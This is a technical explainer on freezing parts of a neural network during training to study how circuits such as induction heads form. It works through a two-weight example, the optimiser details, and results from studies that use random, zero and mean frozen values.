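# Choosing the value at which to freeze part of a neural network, and interpreting what happens after it is unfrozen

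## What does a freezing experiment compare?

To study how a neural network learns, researchers can run a freezing experiment, in which they hold one part of the network fixed for some stretch of training, let the rest learn as usual, and compare the outcome with an ordinary run in which every part learns. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. Researchers in that field more often switch off a component of a trained network and see what the network can no longer do. This shows what the trained network relies on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not support the stronger claim that the component's formation caused the ability to develop. Testing that claim requires intervening in training.

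The frozen component is the part of the network that is held fixed, which can be a whole layer, one attention head or a single weight matrix. Its frozen value is the set of weights or outputs it is held at. A component can be held at its random initial weights, at zero, or at the weights it would have had after a full training run. Most of the difficulty in interpreting these experiments comes from the frozen value, because all of these components are called "frozen" even though different values can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

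### Training, heads and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, written θ. Training starts from random weights. At each step the training program runs a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass) and measures the error with a loss function L. It then works back through the layers to find the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed (the backward pass). Plain gradient descent moves each weight a little way against its gradient:

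θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each weight update. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some step, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers examine the network at successive stages of training.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer adds its output to that vector. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can draw on, and compares them to get attention weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, and adds the result to the current token's vector. Four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) define the head. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out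 an identifiable computation.

The best-studied circuit in transformers involves the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues examined induction heads across dozens of saved checkpoints per model in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later says "Ada" again. At the second "Ada", an induction head attends to the token that followed the first one and raises the probability of "Lovelace". To do this, it needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer to copy information about each token into the token after it, so that "Lovelace" carries information about "Ada" that the induction head can match. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and that most of the models' ability to benefit from earlier context appears in the same period.

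*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that a model can keep its induction ability while the heads responsible for it change. In Pythia 1B, an open language model, zeroing one group of early induction heads reduced accuracy on a synthetic induction test by 10.2 percentage points at the checkpoint where the ability formed. At the final checkpoint, zeroing the same heads changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, and other heads were performing induction. Anyone who freezes "the induction heads" therefore has to specify the checkpoint used to identify them.

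### What a frozen component still does

Freezing a component stops only its updates. As Wimmer, Mehnert and Condurache (2023) explain in *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing*, the forward pass is the same as in a fully trainable network, and the backward pass still runs through the frozen weights. If a frozen layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the error signal is multiplied by the transpose of W on its way to earlier layers. The frozen value therefore affects both the input to later layers and the strength and direction of the learning signal that reaches earlier layers.

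Freezing a layer is different from blocking gradients at it. Marking the layer's weights as non-trainable freezes the layer, but detaching its output from the gradient computation also stops gradients from passing through it to earlier parts of the network that need them to learn. If the network fails to learn in that run, the failure is little evidence about the layer itself.

Wimmer and colleagues survey freezing mainly as a way to make training more efficient, but their formalism also applies here. They split the full weight vector into a trainable part and a part fixed at its random initial values. If the fixed part is set to zero instead, the result is pruning (deleting weights), so pruning before training is a special case of freezing.

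An experiment can also fix a component's output instead of its weights. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) set selected activations, such as a head's attention pattern, to chosen values at every training step while gradients still reach the trainable parts. They call this clamping, after the techniques neuroscientists use to control neural activity directly.

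### Three choices and a baseline

Three choices define a freezing experiment: the frozen value v, the last step s before freezing, and the last frozen step u. The component takes its last ordinary update at step s, stays at v through step u, and trains again from step u + 1, its release. With s = 0 the component never learns before the freeze. If u is the last step of the run, there is no release, and the run is a continued-freeze run. The effect is then a difference between two runs:

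effect(v, s, u) = outcome under (v, s, u) − outcome of the baseline run

Nothing is frozen in the baseline run. The outcome can be the loss at a chosen step, the number of steps to reach some accuracy, or a measurement of the network's internals. For instance, Singh and colleagues score an induction head by its attention to the correct earlier label minus its attention to the incorrect one.

Subtracting one run's result from the other's isolates the effect of freezing only if the runs share everything else, including initial weights and the order of the data. When s is above 0, the design is what Barez and colleagues call a forked-run experiment, in which several continuations start from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor. They describe a result by Frankle and colleagues in which restarting training from an early checkpoint with different random noise in the batches could lead to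 different low-loss regions. Restarts from later checkpoints tended to reach solutions connected by a straight line through weight space along which the loss barely rises. At small s, a gap between one frozen run and one baseline run could therefore be noise, so the comparison needs several random seeds.

If v is simply the component's own value at step s, the component stops where it is. Any other v also replaces its weights at a stroke, so the effect mixes the replacement with the loss of movement. The usual values and the questions they suit are these:

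| Frozen value v | What stays fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Initial value | The component's own random weights from step 0 | Can the rest of the network learn the task if this component never learns? |
| Redraw | New random weights from the same distribution | Does the result depend on the particular random weights the component began with? |
| Zero | Weights or output set to nothing | Can the network learn the task without the component? |
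| Mean | The component's average output over many inputs | Can the network learn if the component supplies its typical output but no information about the current input? |
| Earlier checkpoint | Weights from a step partway through training | What did the component's later learning add? |
| Final checkpoint | Weights from the end of a completed run | How fast does the rest learn when this component is ready from the start? |
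| Idealised activation | A hand-specified output, such as perfect attention to the previous token | How fast does the rest learn when this component's function is perfect, whatever weights would produce it? |

Each row compares the baseline with a different counterfactual, a training history that did not happen. We can answer "Does this component matter?" only after choosing which row to use.

### A network with two weights

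The smallest model in which all this can be worked out by hand has two weights in sequence: y = a·b·x. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that, under suitable starting conditions, a linear network with one hidden layer breaks up into independent pairs of this kind. Let the target product be 1, let the inputs have an average square of 1, and take half the squared error as the loss. Averaged over inputs, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

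Δa = η·b·(1 − ab)

Δb = η·a·(1 − ab)

Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so when a is small, it shrinks b's update, however large the error is.

Start both weights at 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.1, and count the steps until the product p = ab reaches 0.81. In the baseline run the two weights stay equal. For small steps, training is close to a continuous process, and Saxe and colleagues' solution for the time is

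t = (1/2η)·ln[ p_end(1 − p_start) / (p_start(1 − p_end)) ]

With p going from 0.01 to 0.81 this is 5 × ln 422, or about 30 steps. (Iterating the actual updates takes 31, so the approximation is good.)

Now freeze a at some value v. Only b moves, and the remaining error 1 − p shrinks exponentially at a rate ηv², which gives

t = (1/ηv²)·ln[ (1 − p_start) / (1 − p_end) ]

For v = 0.1, the rate is 0.001 and the time is 1000 × ln(0.99/0.19), or about 1,650 steps. For v = 1, the value that a reaches in the baseline run, the rate is 0.1. The product also starts higher, at 0.1, so the time is 10 × ln(0.9/0.19), or about 16 steps. The table also includes runs with other choices of s and u.

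| Run | v | s | u | Steps until ab = 0.81 | Where b is heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | – | 30 | 1 |
| Held at initial value | 0.1 | 0 | end | 1,650 | 10 |
| Held at initial value, released early | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 36 | 1.01 |
| Stopped at step 10 | 0.26 | 10 | end | 240 | 3.8 |
| Stopped at step 20 | 0.60 | 20 | end | 54 | 1.7 |
| Held at trained value | 1 | 0 | end | 16 | 1 |
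| Held at zero | 0 | 0 | end | never | stays at 0.1 |
| Held at a redraw | −0.1 | 0 | end | 1,670 | −10 |

On its own, the run with *a* frozen at zero makes *a* look vital, because *b* never moves and the network learns nothing. Freezing *a* at its initial value makes it look merely helpful, because the network still reaches the target but takes 55 times as long. Freezing it at its trained value makes training *a* look irrelevant, because the network does better than when *a* trains. These conclusions are compatible. The first run shows the effect of removing *a*, the second shows the effect of stopping it from learning, and the third shows that *b* had been held back while *a* was still training.

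The choice of outcome matters almost as much. At step 100, the baseline loss is practically zero, while the run with a held at 0.1 still has a loss of 0.40, barely below its initial value. By step 10,000, both have solved the task. A researcher who compares only final losses would therefore find no effect from freezing a, but would conclude that the network can't do without that component if the experiment stopped at step 100.

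Holding a at 0.1 also changes how the product is split between the two weights. Saxe and colleagues note that gradient descent in this model conserves a² − b², so weights that start equal stay equal and end at 1 each. Freezing a breaks this conservation. The frozen run ends near a = 0.1 and b = 10, which gives the same product, but the loss curves far more sharply there, which matters once a is unfrozen.

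If the redraw sets a to −0.1 and a is frozen there, b has to change sign. It crosses zero after about 10 steps and then moves towards −10, so the delay is small compared with the 1,650 steps needed when a is frozen at any value of that size. But if both weights train from a = −0.1 and b = 0.1, they shrink together towards zero and stop there, because at a = b = 0 neither has a gradient. In this exactly symmetric case, training succeeds with a frozen but fails from the same weights with nothing frozen. In a real network, noise would eventually push the weights off that path. An experiment with a redraw therefore needs a second comparison run that starts from the same redraw with nothing frozen, to separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of freezing them.

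### Plateaus and sudden drops

In the example, the baseline run's loss falls only from 0.49 to 0.43 in the first 10 steps, then drops to 0.21 at step 20 and 0.02 at step 30. Many larger networks have similar loss curves, with a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. Singh and colleagues saw this in two-layer transformers that had to match a query image to one of two labelled examples. The networks first settled at 50% accuracy, guessing between the two labels in the context, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

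The product structure may explain the plateau. When performance depends on a product of several factors that all start small, each factor gets almost no gradient until the others have grown. For a version with three vectors, Singh and colleagues prove that the point where all three are zero is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training that starts near this point leaves it slowly. Freezing all factors but one removes the plateau. In the two-weight model, error falls smoothly and exponentially from the first step in all the frozen runs, including the very slow one at v = 0.1, so losing the plateau doesn't mean that learning is faster.

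A network can change considerably while its loss stays nearly flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to output sums of neighbouring numbers. During the plateau, it already got the first output right, which only requires copying, but tended to repeat itself in the rest. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, yet the share of attention on the relevant positions rose notably. The loss curve is therefore an unreliable guide to s in a freezing experiment, because a component frozen before the loss falls much may already be partly formed.

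### Adam

Plain gradient descent keeps the arithmetic simple, but most transformer experiments use an optimiser called Adam or its variant AdamW, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as the default in many modern frameworks. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. With gₜ as the gradient at step t, the first moment m averages the gradient and the second moment q (usually written v) averages its square:

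mₜ = β₁·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)·gₜ

qₜ = β₂·qₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)·gₜ²

Both start at zero, so early averages come out too small. Bias correction rescales them:

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

q̂ₜ = qₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

The weight then moves by the ratio of the two, and AdamW also shrinks it slightly towards zero:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η·m̂ₜ / (√q̂ₜ + ε) − η·λ·θₜ₋₁

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) lists the standard coefficients in its algorithm: β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, with a learning rate of 0.001. The paper introduced the last term of the update, decoupled weight decay, which acts on the weight directly. Earlier implementations added a penalty on large weights to the loss, so the penalty's gradient passed through both moments, and weights with large gradients shrank less than intended.

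The form above, in which the learning rate multiplies λ, is the one PyTorch uses, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes. Loshchilov and Hutter's original form does not multiply λ by the base learning rate. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the original removes 1% of a weight per step, while PyTorch's form removes 0.001%.

Under these equations, setting a component's gradient to zero does not freeze it, because the first moment left over from earlier steps keeps moving the weights for a while and weight decay keeps shrinking them. The optimiser has to skip the component altogether. The component's moments may then be long out of date when it is unfrozen, which can distort its first updates.

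Adam also changes the size of a freezing effect. Dividing by √q̂ cancels most of the gradient's scale, so a weight with a small, steady gradient moves about η per step, as a weight with a large one does. In the two-weight model with a held at 0.1, plain gradient descent needs 1,650 steps because the gradient of b is small. Adam, with the same learning rate and no weight decay, needs on the order of a hundred, because the number of steps depends mainly on how far b has to move. If a is held at zero, b does not move under either optimiser, because its gradient is exactly zero and both of Adam's moments therefore stay at zero.

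## What does holding a component at its initial value show?

Holding a component at its initial value prevents it from learning but leaves its random function in place, which the rest of the network can adapt to. In the two-weight model, *b* adapted by growing to 10 instead of 1.

If a run with the component held at its initial value solves the task, the component did not need to learn, at least for that architecture and amount of training. The network may still use the component. For example, setting *a* to zero at the end of the run would wipe out the network's output. The baseline run may also solve the task differently, since freezing the component may have made the other parts learn something they would not otherwise have needed.

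Holding layers at their initial values is older than transformers. Some early neural networks kept their bottom layers fixed, and reservoir computing trains a simple readout on top of a fixed random network. In *Reservoir Transformers*, Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) placed random frozen layers between the trained layers of a translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. On a German–English benchmark, an encoder with two of its eight layers frozen reached a validation BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 34.80, against 34.59 with all eight trained. With six layers, freezing two lowered the score from 34.52 to 34.37.

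Shen and colleagues wanted to reduce the compute needed for training, and these scores are sufficient for that purpose. They are weak evidence of what the layers normally learn, because trained layers surround each frozen one and residual connections carry the tokens' vectors past it. The frozen layers were also initialised with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the lengths of vectors, rather than in the usual way.

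### An induction head built around random matrices

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, used freezing to make a circuit easier to interpret. They generated sequences from a set of 65 characters, using the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare. Within each sequence, a few trigger characters were always followed by particular output characters, but the pairing changed from one sequence to the next. Predicting the outputs is therefore a task suited to an induction head. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted over 99% of these outputs correctly when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer predicted about 55% correctly.

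They then simplified the two-layer network so that each remaining trainable matrix had one identifiable job:

| Part of the network | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Token, position and output embeddings | Frozen at random initial values |
| Query matrices, both layers | Fixed to the identity matrix |
| Key matrices, both layers | Trained |
| Value and output matrices, layer 1 | Frozen at random initial values |
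| Value matrix, layer 2 | Frozen at random initial values |
| Output matrix, layer 2 | Trained |
| Feed-forward matrix after layer 2 | Trained |

(The identity is a chosen value, not an initial one, so the query matrices belong to a different counterfactual.)

The frozen matrices do a good deal of work here. Those in layer 1 turn the vector for "a" into a new, random-looking vector, which the previous-token head adds to the next position as a tag. The key matrix in layer 2 has to match a later "a" with that tag. Writing eₖ for the embedding of character k, and using superscripts for layers, the ideal key matrix is

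W_K² = Σₖ eₖ (W_O¹ W_V¹ eₖ)ᵀ

The trained circuit needs W_O¹ and W_V¹ even though they stay frozen at their random initial values, because the formula for the trained matrix includes them. Replacing them with a new random draw after training would change the tags, and the match would fail.

### Why random embeddings are good enough

Random vectors serve as labels because they hardly overlap in high dimensions. Suppose each vector has d random entries with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Its dot product with itself is then about 1. Its dot product with another such vector is a sum of d terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d², so the sum has standard deviation 1/√d. This is 0.088 for d = 128, the width that Bietti and colleagues used.

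A matrix can store 65 pairs of such vectors as W = Σₖ vₖuₖᵀ. To look up the partner of uᵢ, compute a score for every candidate vⱼ:

vⱼᵀWuᵢ = Σₖ (vⱼ·vₖ)(uₖ·uᵢ)

For the correct candidate, one term is about 1 and the rest nearly cancel, so the score is about 1. For a wrong candidate, two terms contain one small factor and the other 63 contain two. Wrong scores therefore scatter around 0 with standard deviation √(2/128 + 63/128²), or about 0.14, and the largest of the 64 is typically about 0.33. If d is 16 instead of 128, the standard deviation rises to 0.61 and the largest wrong score to about 1.4, so the lookup would usually fail. Training can improve on this plain sum, but a network with frozen embeddings still needs to be wide. In tests with widths from 32 to 1,024, Bietti and colleagues found that wider networks learned the layer 2 output matrix faster, and that a width of 128 was enough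 to learn it quickly.

### Freezing for the first 300 iterations

Bietti and colleagues also froze some of the trainable matrices for only the first 300 of 1,000 iterations. For these runs, they removed the feed-forward layer and trained only on the outputs that the context made predictable. For each matrix, they tracked the share of its ideal pairs that it retrieved correctly.

While the layer 2 output matrix was frozen, the key matrices learned essentially nothing. With both key matrices frozen, the output matrix still learned its pairs, although attention was almost uniform and the network's predictions remained poor. Once the key matrices were unfrozen, they learned to direct attention to the right characters, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The layer 2 key matrix was easier to learn with the layer 1 key matrix frozen than the other way round, though training both together seemed to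 help.

The first of these failures is informative because we can explain its mechanism. A key matrix gets a useful gradient only if attending to the right character would raise the probability of the right output, and with a random output matrix it wouldn't. Bietti and colleagues support this with a derivation in a simplified setting, where the induction head forms after one gradient step on the output matrix, then one on the layer 2 key matrix, then one on the layer 1 key matrix.

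To check whether ordinary training follows the same course, the researchers trained an unfrozen version with a nonlinear feed-forward layer and layer normalisation. Its retrieval scores developed much as before. Freezing experiments often omit this comparison, and without it the result applies only to the simplified network. In another variant, with four heads per layer, one head did most of the attending to the previous token, but several shared the induction step, so freezing any one of those might have made little difference.

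### Random weights and random attention patterns

Unlike Bietti and colleagues, who trained the key matrices, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze them in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, which compares three partly frozen transformers with a fully trained one.

Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their random initial values. Its attention patterns can still change during training, because the score between two tokens also depends on their vectors, which the trainable parts shape. MixiT fixes the attention pattern, so each position mixes information from the others in the same random proportions whatever the text. Frozen-MLP trains attention but freezes the feed-forward layers.

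| Task | Fully trained | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Chained induction (k-hop) | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Wikitext, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
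| Fineweb-edu, log perplexity (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

A model can still do the first four tasks when its attention pattern is fixed and random, as in MixiT. It fails at retrieval and chained induction under that constraint, but does both almost as well as a fully trained model when only its query and key matrices are frozen at random values. Dong and colleagues find an induction head in this Frozen-QK network, with a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and a second-layer head that retrieves the answer. They conclude that such circuits can form without learnable attention weights, although MixiT's failure suggests that the attention patterns must still be able to change during training. Their result also qualifies Shen and colleagues' conclusion that a network with self-attention should learn it.

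Language modelling falls in between. Assuming the reported log perplexities use natural logarithms, Frozen-QK's perplexity is about a third higher than the fully trained model's on Wikitext and 12% higher on Fineweb-edu. MixiT's is more than two and a half times the fully trained model's on both. Frozen-QK's retrieval performance also deteriorates sooner than the fully trained model's as the number of pairs grows, so testing only one easy setting would miss part of the performance lost by freezing.

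Spare capacity can also hide the harm from freezing a component. Dong and colleagues trained networks to memorise random associations. When they tuned the model's size for the task, the fully trained network, Frozen-QK and MixiT all reached 100%. In a small model of fixed size, the fully trained network still reached 100%, but Frozen-QK reached only 69%, MixiT 67% and Frozen-MLP 19%. Frozen-QK had only 8% fewer trainable weights than the fully trained network, yet it stored 2.25 bits per trainable weight instead of 2.98.

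Dong and colleagues also prove that a single layer with frozen random query and key matrices can approximate any continuous causal function (one whose output at each position depends only on the input so far) as closely as desired, given enough heads and suitable trained weights. The proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find those weights, or that a network of ordinary size is large enough.

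### Compensation

Training a small part of a network can be enough to compensate for freezing the rest at its initial values. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze everything except the input embeddings and the output layer. For modular addition, this left about 204,000 trainable weights and 25 million frozen ones. At width 1,024, the network's median accuracy over ten random restarts was still 100% on modular addition, retrieval, ten-digit addition and balanced brackets. Zhong and Andreas attribute this to "subspace selection", in which the trained embeddings map the inputs into a small set of directions where the random layers already compute something close to the required function.

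The middle layers of an ordinary transformer learn something important on these tasks. At width 16, the frozen network scored 1.3% on modular addition, while the fully trained one scored 97.2%. On a memorisation task at width 128, the frozen network scored 4.5% and the fully trained one 80.5%.

The fully trained and frozen networks can differ internally even when both perform a task perfectly. On retrieval at width 1,024, the ten most important directions account for 83.5% of the variation in the first-layer output of the fully trained network and 30.0% in the frozen one. On modular addition, they account for 21.5% in the fully trained network and 63.6% in the frozen one. The networks also share some features, including induction-like attention patterns and circular arrangements of the number embeddings. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops the same mechanisms or different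 ones.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found a case where freezing a component changes the mechanism a network learns. They trained networks to memorise which points in a graph are neighbours. With trainable embeddings, the networks arranged the points in space so that distance reflected the number of steps between them, even for pairs that never appeared together in training. With frozen embeddings and one trainable intermediate layer, networks trained on small graphs still fitted the data, but they stored the neighbouring pairs as a lookup table. Measuring only whether the network has memorised the connections would miss this difference.

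The difference is clearer on a harder task. Noroozizadeh and colleagues built large graphs in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. The network was given the far end of a path and had to name the first point on it. Networks with trainable embeddings reached up to 100% accuracy on paths they had never seen in full, but the network with frozen token embeddings failed even after 50,000 passes through the data and a search over training settings. If the embeddings encode distance, finding the answer takes a single comparison, whereas a network using a lookup table has to follow the path back one link at a time. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because they did not prove that the lookup table causes the failure.

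One successful run with the component frozen at its initial value is enough to show that training the component isn't necessary for the measured task, but it doesn't show what role the component normally plays. To investigate that role, researchers need to compare the internals of the frozen and baseline runs, and to try tasks that the frozen run's substitute solution would handle badly.

### When the frozen run fails

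If a network fails when a component is held at its initial value, that doesn't prove the component had to learn, because its initial weights may just work badly as fixed values. Initialisation schemes set the scale of the weights to get training started, and a scale that works well for that purpose can work very badly if it is permanent.

In the two-weight model, lowering the initial value of *a* from 0.1 to 0.01 slows the baseline run only slightly, from 30 steps to about 36. With *a* frozen at its initial value, the same change increases the time from 1,650 steps to about 166,000. In an experiment of any ordinary length, the frozen run would fail completely, and the researcher would conclude that *a* must learn, even though freezing it at 0.5 would have solved the task in 64 steps.

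The problems caused by freezing layers at random values can accumulate with depth. Dong and colleagues trained random transformers of the kind Zhong and Andreas studied on ten-digit addition. They scored 100% with two layers, but 23.53% with eight and 22.88% with sixteen. In deeper random transformers, the vectors for different tokens also became more alike, which leaves later layers less information for telling the tokens apart. MixiT, whose random attention was scaled to prevent this, scored 100% at all three depths. MixiT also trains its feed-forward layers and value matrices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling, but it does show that depth alone doesn't make random attention fail. The number of random attention heads matters too. MixiT scored 34.70% on this task with 16 heads, while its best configuration had 64 heads and scored 100%.

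A recent negative result is open to the same doubt. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen layers from the pretrained language model Gemma with six frozen random layers of the same width. On CA R90, a binary prediction task, the random version's training loss stayed at chance level for 50,000 steps. On copying and addition, it learned something, but less than the version with Gemma's layers. The paper concludes that architecture alone is not enough. But the random layers used GPT-2's standard initialisation, so they differ from the pretrained ones in scale as well as in learned content. Testing random layers scaled to match Gemma's would help to separate the two effects.

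The initial scale also matters when the embeddings are trained. Using a small network and a low learning rate, Noroozizadeh and colleagues obtained the distance-based arrangement when the embeddings began with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a pure lookup table when they began at 1. This is probably because large embeddings move little relative to their size, so training them slowly resembles freezing them. Raising the learning rate brought the distance-based arrangement back.

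The distribution that the frozen weights are drawn from matters, not just its scale. In *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023) analysed an attention layer with frozen random query and key matrices and trained values. They prove that, for some functions of the similarity between query and key, the layer needs fewer training examples when the product of the two matrices is random around the identity than when it is random around zero. With too little data, a layer frozen at one random value could therefore fail where a layer frozen at another succeeds, even though the frozen part learns nothing in either case.

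Finally, each seed gives only one draw of the frozen weights. Training can correct an unlucky draw in a baseline run, but a frozen component keeps it to the end. Fu and colleagues' guarantee for their frozen layer therefore holds only with high probability over the draw, and the error bound loosens as the required probability rises. Zhong and Andreas used ten restarts, Shen and colleagues used three seeds, and *Borrowed Geometry* used two, whose scores were similar (0.474 and 0.493 on CA R90, where lower is better). Dong and colleagues report single scores with no spread, so their large gaps, such as 97% against 11% on retrieval, deserve far more weight than MixiT's two-point lead on Yelp reviews.

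## How do zero, a mean and a new random draw differ from the initial value?

A component frozen at its initial value still passes on information about the input, scrambled by random weights. Setting the component to zero removes its entire output, including this information. Replacing its output with the mean keeps the average contribution but removes everything that varies with the input. A new random draw passes on as much information as the initial weights, but layers that have already trained are adapted to the old weights and may not be able to use the output of the new ones. Freezing a weight matrix at the identity passes its input through unchanged.

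### Zero can stop other parts from learning

In the two-weight model, holding *a* at zero also stopped *b* from learning. The same thing can happen inside one layer of a transformer. Suppose a feed-forward layer computes W₂·f(W₁x), where f is a nonlinear function, and W₂ is frozen at zero. The gradient for W₁ is multiplied by the transpose of W₂, so it is zero, and W₁ never changes even though it isn't frozen. Earlier layers still learn because the residual connection carries the gradient around this layer.

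In an attention head, the effect of freezing at zero depends on which matrix is frozen. If the output matrix is zero, the head contributes nothing. If the query matrix is zero, every score between two tokens is zero, so the softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, gives all available tokens equal weight. The head still outputs an average of the value vectors, and its value and output matrices can still be trained, but the key matrix gets no gradient. A paper that reports a head "frozen at zero" should therefore say which matrix was frozen.

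Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, used zeros to choose which mechanism a small transformer would learn. The transformer had to replace each token in a 15-token sequence with the number of times that token occurred. The researchers froze half of each embedding at zero to keep information about tokens and positions in separate halves. They then froze blocks of the query and key matrices at zero, so that attention could use only one half. The network whose attention could use only positions learned almost the same attention pattern for every sequence, and its feed-forward layer did the counting. In the network whose attention could use only tokens, identical tokens attended more to each other. Both versions reached about 99.9% accuracy.

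Cui and colleagues then unfroze everything, added noise of scale 0.001 to the weights and trained for another 100 epochs. Each network kept its mechanism. The weights moved a distance of only 0.61 in the positional network and 0.46 in the other, compared with about 160 during the frozen stage. Cui and colleagues conclude from this that both solutions are local minima, but the result could look the same if the networks were slowly leaving points that aren't minima. When matching blocks of the query and key matrices are both zero, their gradients are also zero, just as in the two-weight model at a = b = 0, and the small noise gives them only small gradients. The networks also had little error left to correct. The final stage used stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't enlarge small updates as Adam does, so a longer run with Adam would be a harder test.

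### Why a constant matters less during training

In a finished model, holding a component's output at its mean usually does less damage than holding it at zero. Much of that advantage can disappear when the rest of the network is still training. Suppose a component adds its output to a vector h, and the next layer multiplies the sum by W and adds a bias b. If the output is a constant c, the next layer computes

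W(h + c) + b = Wh + (b + Wc)

A network with the output frozen at zero can compute the same function as one with the output frozen at c by using b + Wc as its bias instead of b. So if b is trainable, freezing the output at c or at zero allows exactly the same functions.

For example, a one-dimensional layer W(h + c) + b with W = 2, c = 3 and b = −6 outputs 2h. Setting c to zero after training changes the output to 2h − 6, which is wrong by 6 for every input. If c had been zero throughout training, b could have settled at 0, and the output would still be 2h.

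More generally, let z be the component's normal output, m its mean over inputs and v the constant that replaces it. The average squared change in what the next layer computes is

E‖W(v − z)‖² = ‖W(v − m)‖² + E‖W(z − m)‖²

The first term is a fixed offset. It is zero if v is the mean and ‖Wm‖² if v is zero. During training, the bias can cancel it for any v. The second term comes from the information the component carried about each input, which no bias can restore. Comparing the mean with zero in a finished model therefore measures the offset. Comparing a training run that uses either constant with the baseline run measures how well the network can learn without that information.

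The choice of constant still affects training. It changes the network's starting output by Wc and can slow learning. Suppose h has mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss then has a curvature of 1 in every direction if c = 0, but 10.9 in one direction and 0.092 in another if c = 3. The steep direction lowers the learning-rate limit for stable plain gradient descent from 2 to 0.18, and at any given rate the flat direction takes about 11 times as many steps to learn as with c = 0. Weight decay can also favour one constant over another, because it penalises a large bias.

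### Where the bias cannot absorb the constant

Layer normalisation breaks the equivalence. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so h and 2h come out the same. If the frozen component adds a constant c first, h + c and 2h + c generally come out different, and the next layer can use a distinction that normalisation would otherwise have removed. A large constant also shrinks the contribution of h. If the entries of h have a standard deviation of 1, those of c have a standard deviation of 3, and the two are uncorrelated, normalisation divides both by about 3.2. Most transformer layers read their input through a normalisation step, so this exception applies to most of the experiments that matter here. A trainable bias added to the vector before normalisation, such as the attention block's own output bias, can still absorb c.

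Some networks, such as the Llama-architecture transformers that Dong and colleagues partly froze, have no biases in their linear layers to absorb a constant output. In such a network, a mean output could supply a useful constant that the network would otherwise have to build some other way. An ordinary bias also can't absorb a constant that differs by position, because the bias is the same at every position.

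A mean can also go out of date. Researchers compute it from the component's outputs at one checkpoint, but the layers before the component keep changing. After enough steps, the frozen output may be far from the average output the component would produce if it were switched back on. A trainable bias can compensate for an outdated constant as well as for any other, but it would no longer be accurate to call that constant the component's typical output. Using the mean from the end of a completed run avoids this problem, but it gives the network information from training that has not yet happened.

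### Fixing an attention pattern at its mean

Studies of attention usually average the attention pattern rather than the head's output. With a fixed pattern P, the head's output at position i is Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ·W_V·xⱼ, which still depends on the tokens xⱼ. Only the proportions in which the head mixes them are fixed. A bias can't reproduce this dependence on the tokens, so the network can compute different functions with a mean pattern than with a zero pattern, even during training.

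The earlier evidence comes from finished models. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced the attention patterns in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of pretrained language models. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Replacing every pattern with its mean lowered scores by 8% on average, and replacing half usually made little difference. For the smaller version of RoBERTa, they also tried zero and an identity pattern, in which each token attends only to itself:

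| Attention pattern | Grammaticality | Sentiment | Named entities | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Zero | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Identity | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

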